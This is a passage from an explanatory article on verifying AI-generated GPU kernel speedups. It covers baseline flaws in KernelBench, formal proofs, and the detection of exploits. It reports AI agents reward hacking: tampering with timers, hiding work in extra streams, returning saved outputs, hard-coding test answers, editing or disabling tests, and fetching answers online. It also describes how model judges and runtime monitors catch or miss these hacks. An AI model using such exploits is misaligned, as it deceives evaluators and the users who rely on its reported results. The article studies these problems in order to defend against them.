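The repeat-run test works because a program that does the same arithmetic in the same order gets the same bits every time, while output that depends on leftover memory or thread timing can change between runs. The test needs no tolerance, so it can detect garbage far too small to fail the usual tolerance check.

Comparing the outputs of repeated runs misses anything that is wrong in the same way every time, including the kernel that writes only zeros, the one that skips half of its output, the ReLU shortcut and a precision downgrade. It also misses a cached answer, which is the same in every run. Stray memory can escape detection too if it holds the same values in each run, so Wafer now empties PyTorch's memory pool between runs to make that less likely. The comparison can also miss rare errors. If a race between threads changes the output in one run out of 100,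 five runs have only about a 5% chance of including it.

Comparing every run with the reference, as well as with the other runs, catches some of the remaining errors. Li, Song and colleagues found a kernel that was correct on the first run and badly wrong on the second and third. NVIDIA's Racecheck tool checks for races, and it flagged the softmax kernel with the missing barrier. However, it covers only shared memory, and Martínez and Sorensen saw it report races in NVIDIA's own optimized kernels that were probably false alarms.

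### Proving a kernel correct

Formal verification replaces the test with a mathematical proof, which a computer checks. The proof covers every input the specification allows, so a kernel can't pass by treating the test inputs as a special case. Martínez and Sorensen had AI agents write verified kernels for all 100 Level 1 tasks in KernelBench. The agents used Kuiper, a programming language that combines GPU code with proofs and translates the code into CUDA.

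For a matrix multiplication, the proof goes roughly as follows:

1. The specification states that each number in the output is the sum of products of a row and a column.
2. Each thread has permission to write one number of the output and to read the two input matrices. No two threads can write to the same place, which rules out races.
3. The agent states what is true at every point of the loop: after k steps, the running total is the sum of the first k products. The verifier checks that this holds at the start, when the total is zero, and that each step preserves it.
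4. When the loop ends, the total is therefore the complete sum. A last part of the proof shows that the threads together fill the whole output.

A kernel that skipped half of its output or returned zeros would fail this proof. So would one that behaved differently for a secret input value, which testing has almost no chance of finding.

The guarantee is weaker for rounding. For operations such as ReLU, the proofs establish the exact floating-point result. The paper's text counts 14 such tasks, but its appendix marks 22. For the others, including all matrix multiplications and softmax, the proofs assume exact arithmetic. They establish that the formula is right but don't limit the rounding error, so the left-to-right sum that was off by 53.5 satisfies the same specification as the corrected one. These kernels still need a tolerance test, and all of them passed the one in KernelBench.

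The paper doesn't give figures for the money or hours spent. Once the building blocks existed, a typical kernel took about 60 to 150 lines, but creating those blocks took most of the work and needed human guidance. The kernels are also slower than hand-tuned CUDA. Verifying existing CUDA code avoids that problem but has been less successful. Another project, ProofWright, showed that 74% of its Level 1 kernels were free of memory errors and races, but proved only 14% equivalent to the reference. So most of the kernels with the largest speedups have not been proved correct.

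A proof also depends on the specification, which may not describe the intended operation, and on the verifier, the translation to CUDA, NVIDIA's compiler and the chip. Kuiper's developers still assume a few technical steps without proof. The language has a command that accepts any claim unproved, so the researchers searched every kernel for it. Early on, their agents had also submitted wrappers that only called PyTorch, code that bypassed the verified kernel, and their own test scripts with looser tolerances. The researchers banned all of these and reviewed each solution by hand. The specifications describe only the output, so a verified kernel's measured speedup still depends on the timer and the baseline.

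## Checking the baseline and the task

A speedup depends on the reference as much as on the kernel. If the reference does unnecessary work, a kernel can run 50 times faster, with accurate timing and correct output, and still be no faster than one well-chosen line of PyTorch. Sakana AI published two such cases in September 2025, seven months after apologizing for its first results, in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025).

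### Multiplying by a diagonal matrix

KernelBench's diagonal-matrix task starts from a list of 4,096 numbers and a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. The reference turns the list into a full diagonal matrix and multiplies it by the other matrix, and PyTorch doesn't skip the zeros. According to *Benchmarking the Linear Algebra Awareness of TensorFlow and PyTorch* (2022), ordinary multiplication in both libraries took four times as long on a diagonal matrix as a SciPy program that used the diagonal structure.

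Sakana's system wrote a kernel that uses the familiar shortcut of scaling each row instead of doing a full matrix multiplication. Lange, Sun and colleagues measured a 51.2x speedup on an H100, which is plausible. A full FP32 multiplication of matrices this size takes at least about 2.05 milliseconds on the SXM version of the chip. Scaling the rows takes only 17 million multiplications, but the kernel still has to read the matrix and write an output of the same size. Moving those 134 megabytes takes at least 0.040 milliseconds, so the ratio between the two minimum times is about 51.

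However, a PyTorch user can get nearly all of this gain without a new kernel. PyTorch can multiply each row by its number directly, a feature called broadcasting, and this moves the same 134 megabytes. It helps to split the speedup into two factors:

speedup = (reference time / rewrite time) × (rewrite time / kernel time),

where the rewrite is the simplest PyTorch code that avoids the unnecessary work. Suppose the reference takes 2.05 milliseconds, the rewrite 0.045 and the kernel 0.040. The first factor is then about 46 and the second about 1.1. Only the second measures how good the kernel is.

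Published speedups on this task vary widely, although the kernels all use the same idea. *SemRep* (2026) reports 13.2x on NVIDIA's L40S chip, *KernelZero* (2026) reports 13.6x on an A100, and the CUDA-L1 paper by Li and colleagues reports 64x on an A100. *KernelOPT* (Poddar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest, 88.6x on an H200. The chip explains part of the spread, since the L40S has about a quarter of the H100's memory bandwidth and so takes longer to scale the rows. The two A100 results may differ because one baseline used TF32, which raises that chip's peak rate for the full multiplication eightfold.

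*SemRep* also ran an older kernel from the KernelBench leaderboard on the same L40S and measured a speedup of 12.2. The older kernel wasted time by filling its output with zeros before overwriting them. This real difference in quality between the two kernels changed the speedup by only 8%, while measurement conditions changed it by a factor of almost seven.

### A softmax over a single number

The second case is a Level 2 task that runs a three-dimensional convolution, averages the result over all channels, adds a constant, and applies softmax across the channels. The averaging leaves only one channel, so the softmax is always 1. The task then applies the tanh function and multiplies by a fixed scaling factor, so every output value is tanh(1) (about 0.76) times that factor, whatever the input.

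Sakana's system produced a kernel that writes this constant, with a comment explaining why. Lange, Sun and colleagues recorded a speedup of 123.6 times. The printed code still contains the convolution loops, but nothing uses their result, so the compiler probably deletes them.

Testing the kernel on more inputs wouldn't reveal the problem, because the kernel's answer is right for all ordinary inputs, as a formal proof would confirm. The task is flawed because it requires a lot of computation and then discards the result. The simplest rewrite just fills an array with a constant, which no kernel can do much faster than PyTorch.

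### From 3.13 to 1.49

Lange, Sun and colleagues found these cases after running their system on all 200 tasks in Levels 1 and 2 of KernelBench. The average speedup was 3.13, well above that of the specialized model Kevin. When they excluded the flawed tasks, it fell to 1.49. They excluded a task if it met any of five criteria:

- All output values lie between −0.01 and 0.01, where rounding errors can hide a wrong answer.
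- The output's standard deviation is below 0.01 across different random weights and inputs.
- The output is too uniform along one of its dimensions.
- The output changes by less than 0.01 when only the inputs change.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, judges that the baseline is inefficient or does redundant work.

The list of excluded tasks has 19 from Level 1 and almost 70 from Level 2. If the average of 3.13 is an ordinary mean that includes the two kernels described above, they add (51.2 + 123.6)/200, or about 0.87, to it.

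The fifth criterion is the weakest because it depends on a model's opinion, which is the only ground for about 60 of the exclusions. Some of these exclusions are hard to defend. One excluded task multiplies two matrices, adds a bias and applies ReLU, a sequence common in neural networks, so a kernel that fuses those steps is useful. The figure of 1.49 is a fair summary for the remaining tasks, but it doesn't show that every gain on the excluded ones was meaningless.

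### METR's filter and the repaired benchmark

The other four criteria follow the example of METR, which had filtered KernelBench in February 2025. METR put the number of tasks it removed from Levels 1 to 3 at 45, while the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab later gave it as 43. Several kinds of task failed the filter:

- **Constant answers.** The outputs of a softmax over n numbers add up to 1, so their mean is always 1/n.
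- **Inputs outside an operation's useful range.** ReLU applied to x − 2 gives zero for every x between 0 and 1.
- **Averages over very large inputs.** The mean of a million random numbers between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of about 0.0003. A kernel that returns 0.5 without reading them would pass at a tolerance of 0.01.
- **Networks with memory.** Some recurrent networks kept their internal state from one call to the next, so METR changed them to take it as an input.

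METR fixed some tasks by varying the network's weights or the spread of the inputs between tests. It had no rule against wasteful reference implementations, and it listed the simple PyTorch baselines among the remaining limitations. The diagonal-matrix task meets all four measured criteria in Sakana's table, so this kind of filter keeps it. The highest speedup in METR's filtered results was 30x.

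For v0.1, the benchmark's developers at the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab replaced a task only if they could not fix it. They replaced two Level 1 tasks, one that computed the product of many numbers and one that computed a loss function based on cosine similarity. Other loss functions needed smaller corrections, such as averaging instead of summing.

Most of the Level 2 repairs fixed steps that canceled each other out. In some tasks, a softmax came after a global mean, as in Sakana's example. In others, a pooling step undid the enlargement from the convolution before it, or a second normalization had no effect. The developers had included such steps to make the tasks more complex. To repair them, they moved the averaging to a sensible place and restored missing layers so that the output would depend on the input. On Level 3, recurrent networks now take their state as an input and return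 it, as in METR's version.

But the lab kept some of the redundant operations that METR had flagged, saying that they occur in ordinary use, for instance in classification, or reveal difficult edge cases.

A few flawed tasks remained after the repairs. Zhang and colleagues, whose published examples use the enlarged v0.1 inputs, found three Level 2 tasks whose answer is always zero. In one, a step replaces every positive number with zero, and the next does the same to every negative number. GPT-5.5 recognized all three patterns and returned zeros, for speedups of 34, 71 and 235. Adding these three results to the other 97 would raise its geometric mean speedup on Level 2 from 0.85 to about 0.98.

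Such tasks are easy to find. Zhang and colleagues ran every reference with three random seeds on each of four versions of the inputs, and looked for tasks whose output stayed the same across the seeds in all four. Testing only the original version would also have flagged many sound tasks, mostly untrained deep networks whose outputs barely vary.

### Which PyTorch to compare with

Even a sensible task has several possible baselines, since PyTorch can run the same code in its default mode or through its compiler. Sakana's new benchmark, robust-kbench, shows how much this choice matters. It replaces the KernelBench tasks with operations from real applications, including a small digit classifier, an image-recognition network and the language model Llama, and covers both the forward pass and the backward pass used in training. Each kernel has to be correct for several input sizes, whereas KernelBench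 tests one, and for several random seeds and ways of initializing the weights, with a tolerance of 0.00001.

These are some of the forward kernels on an H100, with the smaller of the two speedups in the last column:

| Operation | Speedup over default PyTorch | Speedup over compiled PyTorch | Speedup over the faster of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 12.52 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Llama normalization (RMSNorm) | 3.93 | 2.39 | 2.39 |
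| Digit classifier: convolution, ReLU, pooling | 3.40 | 5.49 | 3.40 |
| ResNet block | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.49 |
| Llama feedforward block | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Digit classifier: cross-entropy loss | 0.91 | 24.87 | 0.91 |

The layer-normalization kernel ran twelve times as fast as PyTorch's default mode but less than a fifth as fast as compiled PyTorch. These figures imply that compiled PyTorch ran about 70 times as fast as the default mode on this input, so the default mode must have been very inefficient here.

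Compiled code can be a weaker baseline than the default mode, as the last row shows. For the loss function, it took 27 times as long, probably because overhead dominates on such a small task. CUDA-L1's results show a milder version of this, with a median speedup over all of KernelBench of 1.42 against default PyTorch and 1.72 against compiled PyTorch. The safest baseline is whichever standard option is fastest on each task, because a user can choose it.

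### KernelBench-Verified

Numerical precision can change the baseline as much as the compiler does. By default, PyTorch multiplies FP32 matrices at full precision and leaves the much faster TF32 mode off. A generated kernel that turns on TF32 and calls NVIDIA's own library can therefore look several times faster, though a user could get the same gain by changing one setting. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang and colleagues turned TF32 on for the baseline and required each kernel to be correct on the original inputs and the three rescaled versions. At a tolerance of 0.001, these two changes lowered GPT-5.5's average from 1.43 to 0.88.

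The two corrections affect the two levels differently. On Level 2, where matrix multiplications and convolutions dominate, the TF32 baseline lowered GPT-5.5's geometric mean from 1.67 to 0.88, and the extra inputs then lowered it to 0.85. On the single operations of Level 1, the extra inputs lowered it from 1.37 to 1.17, and the TF32 baseline then lowered it to 0.90. Many of those operations involve no matrix multiplication, so TF32 can't speed up their baseline, but they are easy to fake if all the inputs are positive.

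Zhang and colleagues also counted the tasks on which the faster baseline cut at least one model's speedup by half or more, and those on which the extra inputs exposed at least one wrong kernel. Of the 250 tasks, 53 met only the first condition, 29 met only the second, six met both, and 162 met neither.

This table shows what remained for the seven models, which the researchers tested in May 2026 with five attempts per task. A win is a task on which the model's best correct kernel beat PyTorch. Wins are out of 247 tasks, because the researchers removed the three constant ones. The average covers only tasks the model solved.

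| Model | Tasks solved | Wins | Geometric mean speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 131 (53.0%) | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.7% | 127 (51.4%) | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.8% | 106 (42.9%) | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.9% | 104 (42.1%) | 0.60 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 93.5% | 101 (40.9%) | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.3% | 100 (40.5%) | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.9% | 98 (39.7%) | 0.61 |

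A set of kernels can be useful even if its average speedup is below 1, because a user would keep only the kernels that are faster than PyTorch and use PyTorch for the rest. METR's metric reflects this by counting the speedup as 1 when every attempt was slower than the reference. METR also allowed most models 300 attempts per task. Its averages of 1.8 and 2.0 would therefore not be comparable with 0.88 even if the baselines were the same.

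TF32 is also an imperfect baseline, because a kernel that computes in full FP32 has to beat a less accurate program. This comparison is usually reasonable for neural networks, but someone who needs full precision should turn TF32 off for both programs.

The average covers only solved tasks, so it also depends on which tasks a model fails and means little without the number solved. When Zhang and colleagues tightened the tolerance from 0.001 to 0.0001, GPT-5.5's average on Level 1 rose from 0.90 to 1.25, although no kernel had become faster. The average rose because the share of tasks solved fell from 99% to 83%, and most of the tasks that dropped out had slow kernels.

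A faster kernel can also use more memory. Of GPT-5.5's correct kernels, 28% used more peak memory than PyTorch, which matters if a model barely fits in the chip's memory.

### What the hidden tests missed

The researchers then looked for exploits among the kernels that had survived both corrections. They had two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, read the code of 453 winning kernels. Both judges flagged the same six. One passage of the paper calls all six confirmed hacks, but the manual review cleared two of them, which had only fixed the length of a loop to suit the size of the task. The other four were:

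1. **Hinge loss (Kimi K2.6, speedup 8.3).** The kernel matches each target value with a row of the data instead of a column. The final answer is an average over about a billion random numbers, so the mistake hardly changes it.
2. **Cumulative product (GPT-5.5, 4.3).** The kernel stops when the running product is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and leaves zeros in the remaining places.
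3. **Normalization in an image network (Gemini 3 Flash, 1.1).** The kernel divides by the square root of 32 instead of calculating the length of the vector. The two are equal unless one of the 32 parts of the vector is zero or nearly so.
4. **Recurrent network (Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1.02).** The kernel starts from zeros, where the reference starts from random numbers. After 512 steps the starting point no longer makes a visible difference.

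The first is plainly wrong, and it relies on the weakness METR had described in tasks that average over large inputs. The second is harder to judge. Zero times any finite number is zero, so the kernel gives the right answer unless an infinity or an undefined value comes later in the row. But its speed depends on the test data. With inputs between 0 and 1, the product reaches zero within about 150 of the 32,768 steps, and the kernel skips the rest. With inputs close to 1, it would have to compute far more steps. Multiplying the inputs by 3 would have made the product grow, but the researchers had dropped that version for this task because the reference failed on it. They also timed kernels only on the original inputs, so a speedup that depends on the data could go unnoticed.

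Four hacks out of 453 is 0.9%, but the true number of bad kernels is probably higher. Claude alone flagged eight more, which Zhang and colleagues describe as incorrect simplifications that happened to stay within the tolerance. Counting those would bring the total to 12, or 2.6%. The audit was also incomplete, since it covered five of the seven models and the table above implies at least 509 wins for any five.

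For the four tasks with hacks, the researchers removed the test inputs and sizes from the prompt and generated new kernels, none of which repeated the exploit. They did not do this for the whole benchmark because someone would have to describe each task's inputs by hand.

### Is removing redundant work cheating?

Researchers disagree about kernels that give the right answer by skipping work the reference didn't need to do. Li and colleagues present the diagonal-matrix result as a real 64-fold gain and one of CUDA-L1's best examples, arguing that the model found a better algorithm. Multiplying an N × N diagonal matrix by an N × M matrix this way takes on the order of NM steps instead of N²M. *CUDA Agent* (2026) describes the same trick as exploiting the algebra of the problem, while acknowledging that the reference does unnecessary work.

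Lange, Sun and colleagues list the same task as compromised. They classify its baseline as inefficient because it doesn't use broadcasting, and they want a benchmark to measure gains that carry over to practical use. The 51-fold speedup doesn't carry over, because a competent programmer wouldn't write the baseline code it is measured against.

The Stanford lab keeps some redundant operations because real programs contain them. Many PyTorch users are not performance experts, and a tool that finds and removes wasted computation from their programs would save them time and money.

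Zhang and colleagues judged tasks by whether the output depends on the input, so they excluded the three that always give zero but kept three others in which algebra makes most of the work unnecessary. One of these averages the output of a convolution, and a kernel can compute that average from the sum of the inputs and the sum of the filter's weights without running the convolution. GPT-5.5 or another top model gained more than tenfold on each of the three. Sakana's list of compromised tasks includes all three.

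The two groups also disagree about GELU. The KernelBench reference builds it from seven separate operations, and Lange, Sun and colleagues exclude the task because this baseline is inefficient. Zhang and colleagues present GPT-5.5's fused kernel, which has a speedup of 8.5, as a good example of genuine optimization. Both descriptions are accurate. The kernel avoids most of the memory traffic, but PyTorch has a built-in function for this version of GELU, and calling it would probably give a user most of the same speedup.

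Removing redundant work isn't cheating if the answer stays correct for every input the task allows, but claims based on the speedup can still be false. The diagonal-matrix result is good evidence that a model can spot wasteful code, but it is no evidence that the model can write a faster matrix multiplication. Zhang and colleagues' rule is useful for removing bad tasks from a benchmark, because a task with a constant answer tests only whether a model can spot wasteful code. But the rule doesn't exclude the diagonal-matrix task, so it can't replace an explanation of where the speedup came from.

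A reader needs the following to make sense of such a figure:

- the baseline's code, its precision setting and whether the compiler was on;
- the running times in milliseconds, the GPU and the input sizes;
- for any kernel that skips work, the running time of the same shortcut in plain PyTorch;
- the average with and without those tasks, and the number of tasks that the system failed.

*KernelOPT* comes closer to this than most papers. In the abstract, Poddar and colleagues state that their gains include lower precision and task-specific simplifications, and that the 88.6-fold diagonal-matrix result is not a general improvement in matrix multiplication. Their baseline is PyTorch's compiler with its most thorough automatic tuning. They report a geometric mean speedup of 1.40 over all 100 Level 1 tasks alongside the more flattering 2.54 for the 36 tasks that improved by more than 3%. They also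 acknowledge that their prompts contained conflicting instructions about TF32, with a warning against it in one part of the system and a recommendation to use it in another. Some of the 1.40 speedup may therefore come from lower precision, and measuring how much would require another run with both programs at the same precision.

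## Inspecting code and transcripts for exploits

A program can have a plausible speed, an accurate timing, matching output and a fair baseline, and still be an exploit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote one on GSO, a benchmark that asks AI agents to speed up real software libraries. The task was to select rows from a dataset. If the requested row numbers are consecutive, the library can take one slice of the data, which is about 100 times as fast as collecting the rows individually. A human expert's version checked every number in the list, but the model's checked only the first, middle and last. A request for rows 0, 1, 2, 7 and 4 passes that check, and the user gets row 3 instead of row 7. The benchmark tested consecutive, reversed and random lists, none of which exposed the error. *Hungry, hungry reward hackers, and how we catch them* (Shetty and Jain, 2025) describes this case and others that a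 language model found by reading the code.

Developers don't always report whether anyone inspected the code. A table in *CompoundingKernel* (2026), current to November 2026, lists kernel-writing systems and their measures against cheating. For AlphaEvolve and an agent called KDA, it has a dash, meaning the source doesn't state any.

### Reading the code

An expert who reads a kernel checks whether it uses all of its input, computes all of its output, and does so on every call. Hari and colleagues sorted the exploits in their own study into types, which also make a good checklist:

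- The kernel ignores its input and returns a constant or a saved result.
- It skips a step, such as adding a bias or limiting the range of the values.
- It computes part of the output and fills the rest with zeros.
- It replaces a complicated function with a simple formula that fits only the benchmark's inputs.
- It relabels the layout of a matrix instead of moving the data, although the task asks for a transposed copy.

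The last type shows why reading takes judgment. Relabeling is fine if the next operation can handle the new layout, and Hari and colleagues acknowledge that they rejected it out of caution. They accepted other flaws because these hardly affect speed. One kernel they accepted saved a copy of the network's weights, which would go out of date if someone changed the weights in place.

Reading the code and transcripts is the most flexible method, but it is slow. The agents in *SOL-ExecBench* made about 4,060 submissions, so a reader spending ten minutes on each would need about 680 hours. NVIDIA reserves human review for kernels that are candidates for a new baseline, because an undetected exploit there would distort every later score.

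Some submissions to the benchmark loaded compiled machine code disguised as a string of text, so reviewers had no source code to read for that part. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Huawei's Ascend chips, refers such precompiled files to manual review. Anyone judging a speed claim can reasonably reject these files unless the developer supplies the source.

### Searching the source for patterns

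A rule-based scan checks every program for known warning signs, takes almost no compute, and gives the same result each time. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes a scan that runs before compilation. It parses the Python code into a syntax tree, which is more reliable than searching the text, and rejects a candidate that contains no CUDA kernel, uses an existing library for all the work, or changes its input in place.

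A program can easily satisfy such rules without doing the work. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) lists a trick in which the candidate calls the reference operation directly, often inside an error handler. A program could include a custom kernel that always fails and then fall back on PyTorch. A rule that only looks for a kernel would accept it. KernelBench's developers offer a scanner based on text patterns, but they warn that its list of hacks is incomplete and that it can't replace checks at run time.

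### Watching what the program runs

A profiler, which records the kernels a GPU executes, can show whether a custom kernel did the computation. Hari and colleagues compared the kernel names in the profiler's log with those of known library kernels. If every kernel came from a library, they excluded the attempt. *CANN Bench* likewise gives credit for speed only if it detects the submitted kernel running.

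The profiler is most useful when the exploit is hard to see in the code. One submission to *SOL-ExecBench* used CUDA Graphs to record its kernel launches and replay them, but its kernel ran in a different stream from the one PyTorch was recording. During the recording, the kernel ran normally and filled the output with correct numbers. The recording was empty, however, so the timed replays did nothing. Someone reading the code would have to know how two software libraries share streams to notice this, while a profiler would show that no kernel ran during the timed replays.

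*SOL-ExecBench* runs several other checks of this type. Its harness counts the program's threads, verifies that the timing functions are still at their original memory addresses, and moves the inputs by 256 bytes before every timed run so that a program can't use an address to look up a saved answer. Each check covers one known exploit. The harness in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* keeps the reference output in memory until the comparison is over, so the candidate kernel can't receive that memory as its own buffer. A kernel could still pick up a temporary copy of the answer that the reference had already released, which may be how the exploit in Sakana's harness worked.

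Runtime checks also can't detect a bad shortcut that the program carries out openly. For example, the three-point test for consecutive rows runs in the right process, in the right stream and on every call.

### Model judges and what they flagged

A language model can read thousands of programs and detect exploits that no rule describes. Shetty and Jain's HackDetector gives GPT-5 a case file with the tests, the expert's change to the library, the agent's change, and a short list of criteria for a real improvement. GPT-5 judges each case several times. HackDetector takes the majority verdict and uses its share of the votes as a measure of confidence.

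Repeated votes reduce random errors but not systematic ones. If a judge errs on 10% of cases and its errors are independent, a majority of five votes errs on only about 0.9%. But one model reading the same file five times will often make the same mistake each time, so the actual improvement is smaller.

HackDetector classified 30% of the average model's solutions as reward hacks, including some that failed the correctness tests. Hacks that passed the tests made up 18% of attempts on average and up to 30% for OpenAI's o3. GSO counts a task as solved only if the agent achieves at least 95% of the expert's speedup. At that threshold the hack rate was 1% to 5%, which was still enough to move o3 from second place to sixth on the leaderboard. Shetty and Jain tuned the detector by checking hundreds of its detections by hand, which reduces false positives but can't show how many hacks it misses.

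*SOL-ExecBench* combined a model judge with runtime checks. This is how its 589 rejected submissions break down:

| Exploit | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Lower precision than the task specifies | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replaced timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
| Work hidden in extra streams | 100 | 2.5% |
| Saved outputs | 67 | 1.6% |
| All others | 29 | 0.7% |
| Total | 589 | 14.5% |

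Nearly half of the rejections were for lower precision, which is a legitimate optimization under other rules. Without them, the share is about 8%. Replacing a timing function, however, has no legitimate purpose in a kernel, so the 134 cases are strong evidence that agents tamper directly with timing.

### A study that filtered its own results

Hari and colleagues applied three filters to their own kernels in March 2026: the comparison with the hardware limit, the profiler check for library calls, and a model judge. The judge receives the candidate, the reference and an estimate of the arithmetic and memory traffic the task requires, which makes missing work easier to spot.

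Each configuration had a budget of 40 attempts on each of 59 tasks, or 2,360 in total. The filters removed between 7 and 314 attempts per configuration, or 0.3% to 13% of that budget. The upper end is uncertain because a table in the same paper lists 395 for one GPT-5-mini configuration, or 17%. These percentages would all be higher if calculated as a share of the attempts that passed the correctness test.

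Many of the rejected programs were correct and fast. When Hari and colleagues included library-only programs, one GPT-5-mini configuration's average speedup rose from 1.27 to 2.28. They exclude these programs because the study measures how well models write kernels, but the programs would still be useful to someone who only wants faster code.

The judge also distinguished new exploits from inherited ones. Once an agent had found an exploit, its later attempts tended to keep it, especially with stronger models, so a large number of rejected attempts may come from only a few discoveries.

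The filters were still needed when the agent was told not to cheat. The researchers reran four GPT-5-mini configurations with explicit instructions against library-only programs and gaming. Library-only attempts fell from 536 to 95 in total, but attempts the judge labeled as gaming rose from 97 to 126. The researchers ran each version only once, so the rise could be due to chance, but there is no sign of a general improvement.

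They then applied a similar review to Sakana's archive of kernels to make the comparison with their own results fair. For each task, the judge read the fastest kernel listed as correct. If it rejected that kernel, it moved to the next fastest until it accepted one or none remained. Two of the 59 tasks had no correct kernel in the archive. For the other 57, the judge read 450 kernels and accepted 52, leaving five tasks without an accepted kernel.

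The judge rejected 88% of the kernels it read, but this rate can't be applied to the whole archive because the review started with the fastest kernels, where exploits concentrate, and stopped at the first acceptable one. The judge also rejected kernels that only called PyTorch, which Sakana's rules allowed. The accepted kernels had an average speedup of 1.13 by Sakana's timings, which Hari and colleagues did not repeat.

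### KernelGuard in live competitions

*KernelBot* is an open platform for GPU programming competitions. Its evaluation code is public, and it publishes every submission when a contest ends. Programmers can learn from the good kernels, but later competitors can also copy any exploit that went unnoticed. In 2026, Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues reported in *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard* that exploits such as manipulated timers and physically impossible scores were getting past the platform's checks.

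Their defense, KernelGuard, has three layers. Expert-written rules catch known exploits, a cautious version of the hardware limit catches impossibly fast times, and a model judge with access to tools investigates further. When the judge finds an exploit with high confidence, the finding becomes a new rule. That rule rejects later copies using very little compute, so the compute-heavy investigation needs to happen only once. The released version is a rule-based detector that can scan one submission or a whole dataset.

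Three competitions on AMD chips drew 182,798 submissions in 32 days, or about 5,700 a day. Reading each one for ten minutes would take about 120 people working full time.

Before KernelGuard, 4,889 of 141,800 submissions (3.45%) were hacks. Afterward, 152 of 40,998 (0.37%) were. The rate fell by almost 90%, but cheating may have fallen by less. Competitors whose exploits no longer earn points have good reason to stop submitting them, but also to look for exploits that the detector doesn't recognize, which the second figure wouldn't include.

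### What a transcript adds

A transcript is the log of an agent's work. It contains the instructions, the model's comments and reasoning, its tool calls and their results, according to *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a post by Britain's AI Security Institute. It can show that an agent copied its answer from the internet or read the scoring code, even when the final program contains no sign of either. Transcripts help less with accidental exploits. For example, if an agent forgets to fill part of a buffer and passes because of leftover memory, its transcript will contain nothing suspicious.

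The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, searched its old evaluation logs for cheating. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains the method. Three models read each transcript along with a list of known types of cheating, examples of what does and doesn't count, and the intended solution. Each model gives a confidence score from 1 to 10, and CAISI reports a case if the average is at least 5. Averaging reduces false alarms, but it can exclude a case that one model correctly flagged. For example, scores of 9, 4 and 1 average 4.7, so CAISI would not report that case.

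People then checked every reported case of successful cheating, and there were few. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents must fix real software bugs, CAISI found that o4-mini had passed 5 of 498 tasks with code that satisfied the tests without fixing the problem. In one, it disabled the failing check. On the hacking benchmark Cybench, GPT-5 found the answer online three times and o3 once.

Failed attempts were much more common than successful ones. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess Cybench's secret strings, and none succeeded. Several models edited the test files on SWE-bench Verified, which had no effect because the scoring system restores the files before scoring. Failed attempts don't inflate scores, but evaluators can learn from them which loopholes agents will look for and which defenses work.

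CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with reviewers that flag too much, then narrowing the criteria as people check the results. Cases where the reviewers disagree help identify unclear rules. Giving the reviewers the intended solution made them considerably more reliable. CAISI also urges evaluators to publish transcripts. Because the logs of SWE-bench submissions are public, outsiders could later measure the effect of a loophole that nobody knew about when the agents ran.

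### Hidden tests, file checks and judges compared

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) tested three exploit-detection methods on the same programs in *EVILGENIE*. They gave coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems. Each agent worked in a folder containing the tests and the testing script, and could read or edit both. The researchers withheld 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agents. Nine of the problems were ambiguous, meaning the tests were wrong or accepted only one of several valid answers.

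The main comparison covers OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. Human reviewers confirmed 14 hacks in their 462 submissions, and nearly all of these were programs with hard-coded test answers.

Hidden tests caught seven of the 14 hacks, all of which had passed the visible tests. Of the other seven, four passed every test and three failed even the visible ones. The hidden tests also flagged seven submissions that weren't hacks. Three used a rule of thumb that works only for some inputs, and four were genuine attempts that were too slow or missed a special case.

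File checks flagged six submissions, all by Gemini, but none had a false score. In five, the agent deleted the tests after passing them, apparently to tidy up. In the sixth, it edited the testing script, but its program was also correct under the original script.

**Model judges** did best. On the 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code, GPT-5's one error on problems with sound tests was a false positive, meaning it flagged a legitimate submission as a hack. On the ambiguous problems, it made two false positives and missed two hacks. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors on the problems with sound tests.

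The sample is too small to rank the good judges. Gabor and colleagues report 12 true hacks in those 308 submissions, although their tables add up to 11. A judge that missed two of 11 could have a true miss rate anywhere from about 2% to 52%. People reviewed every flagged submission but only spot-checked the others, so a hack that no method flagged would probably count as honest.

### How far to trust a model judge

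GPT-5's false-accusation rate in that study was 1% of honest submissions, which sounds negligible. But three of its 12 accusations were false, because honest submissions were so much more common than hacks. In general, if a share h of programs are exploits, the judge catches a share s of them, and it wrongly flags a share f of honest programs, then

share of flags that are right = hs / (hs + (1 − h)f).

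METR measured GPT-5's hacking on longer and more complex tasks. Gabor and colleagues report that METR found hacking in 2.3% of runs, and that its judge missed 16.7% of hacks and wrongly flagged 4.6% of runs without hacking. At those rates, only about 30% of the judge's flags would be correct. The judge would still be very useful, since people would need to review only about 6% of the runs, but a flag alone would not be enough reason to reject a result.

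In the blog post *When the AI Safety Net Catches the Wrong Fish*, a programmer describes spending a few hours optimizing a kernel for a public METR challenge in which Claude checks submissions for reward hacking, and reports that the system raised false alarms. One person's account is weak evidence of how often this happens, but false alarms are to be expected given METR's own figures.

Two judges can also disagree about the same code. In the KernelBench-Verified audit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged eight kernels that GPT-5.5 did not.

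Lange and colleagues measured the accuracy of model judges on kernels directly, for robust-kbench. They built three, which predict whether a kernel will fail to compile, access memory incorrectly or give wrong numbers. The accuracy was 82%, 80% and 73% respectively. These figures need some care:

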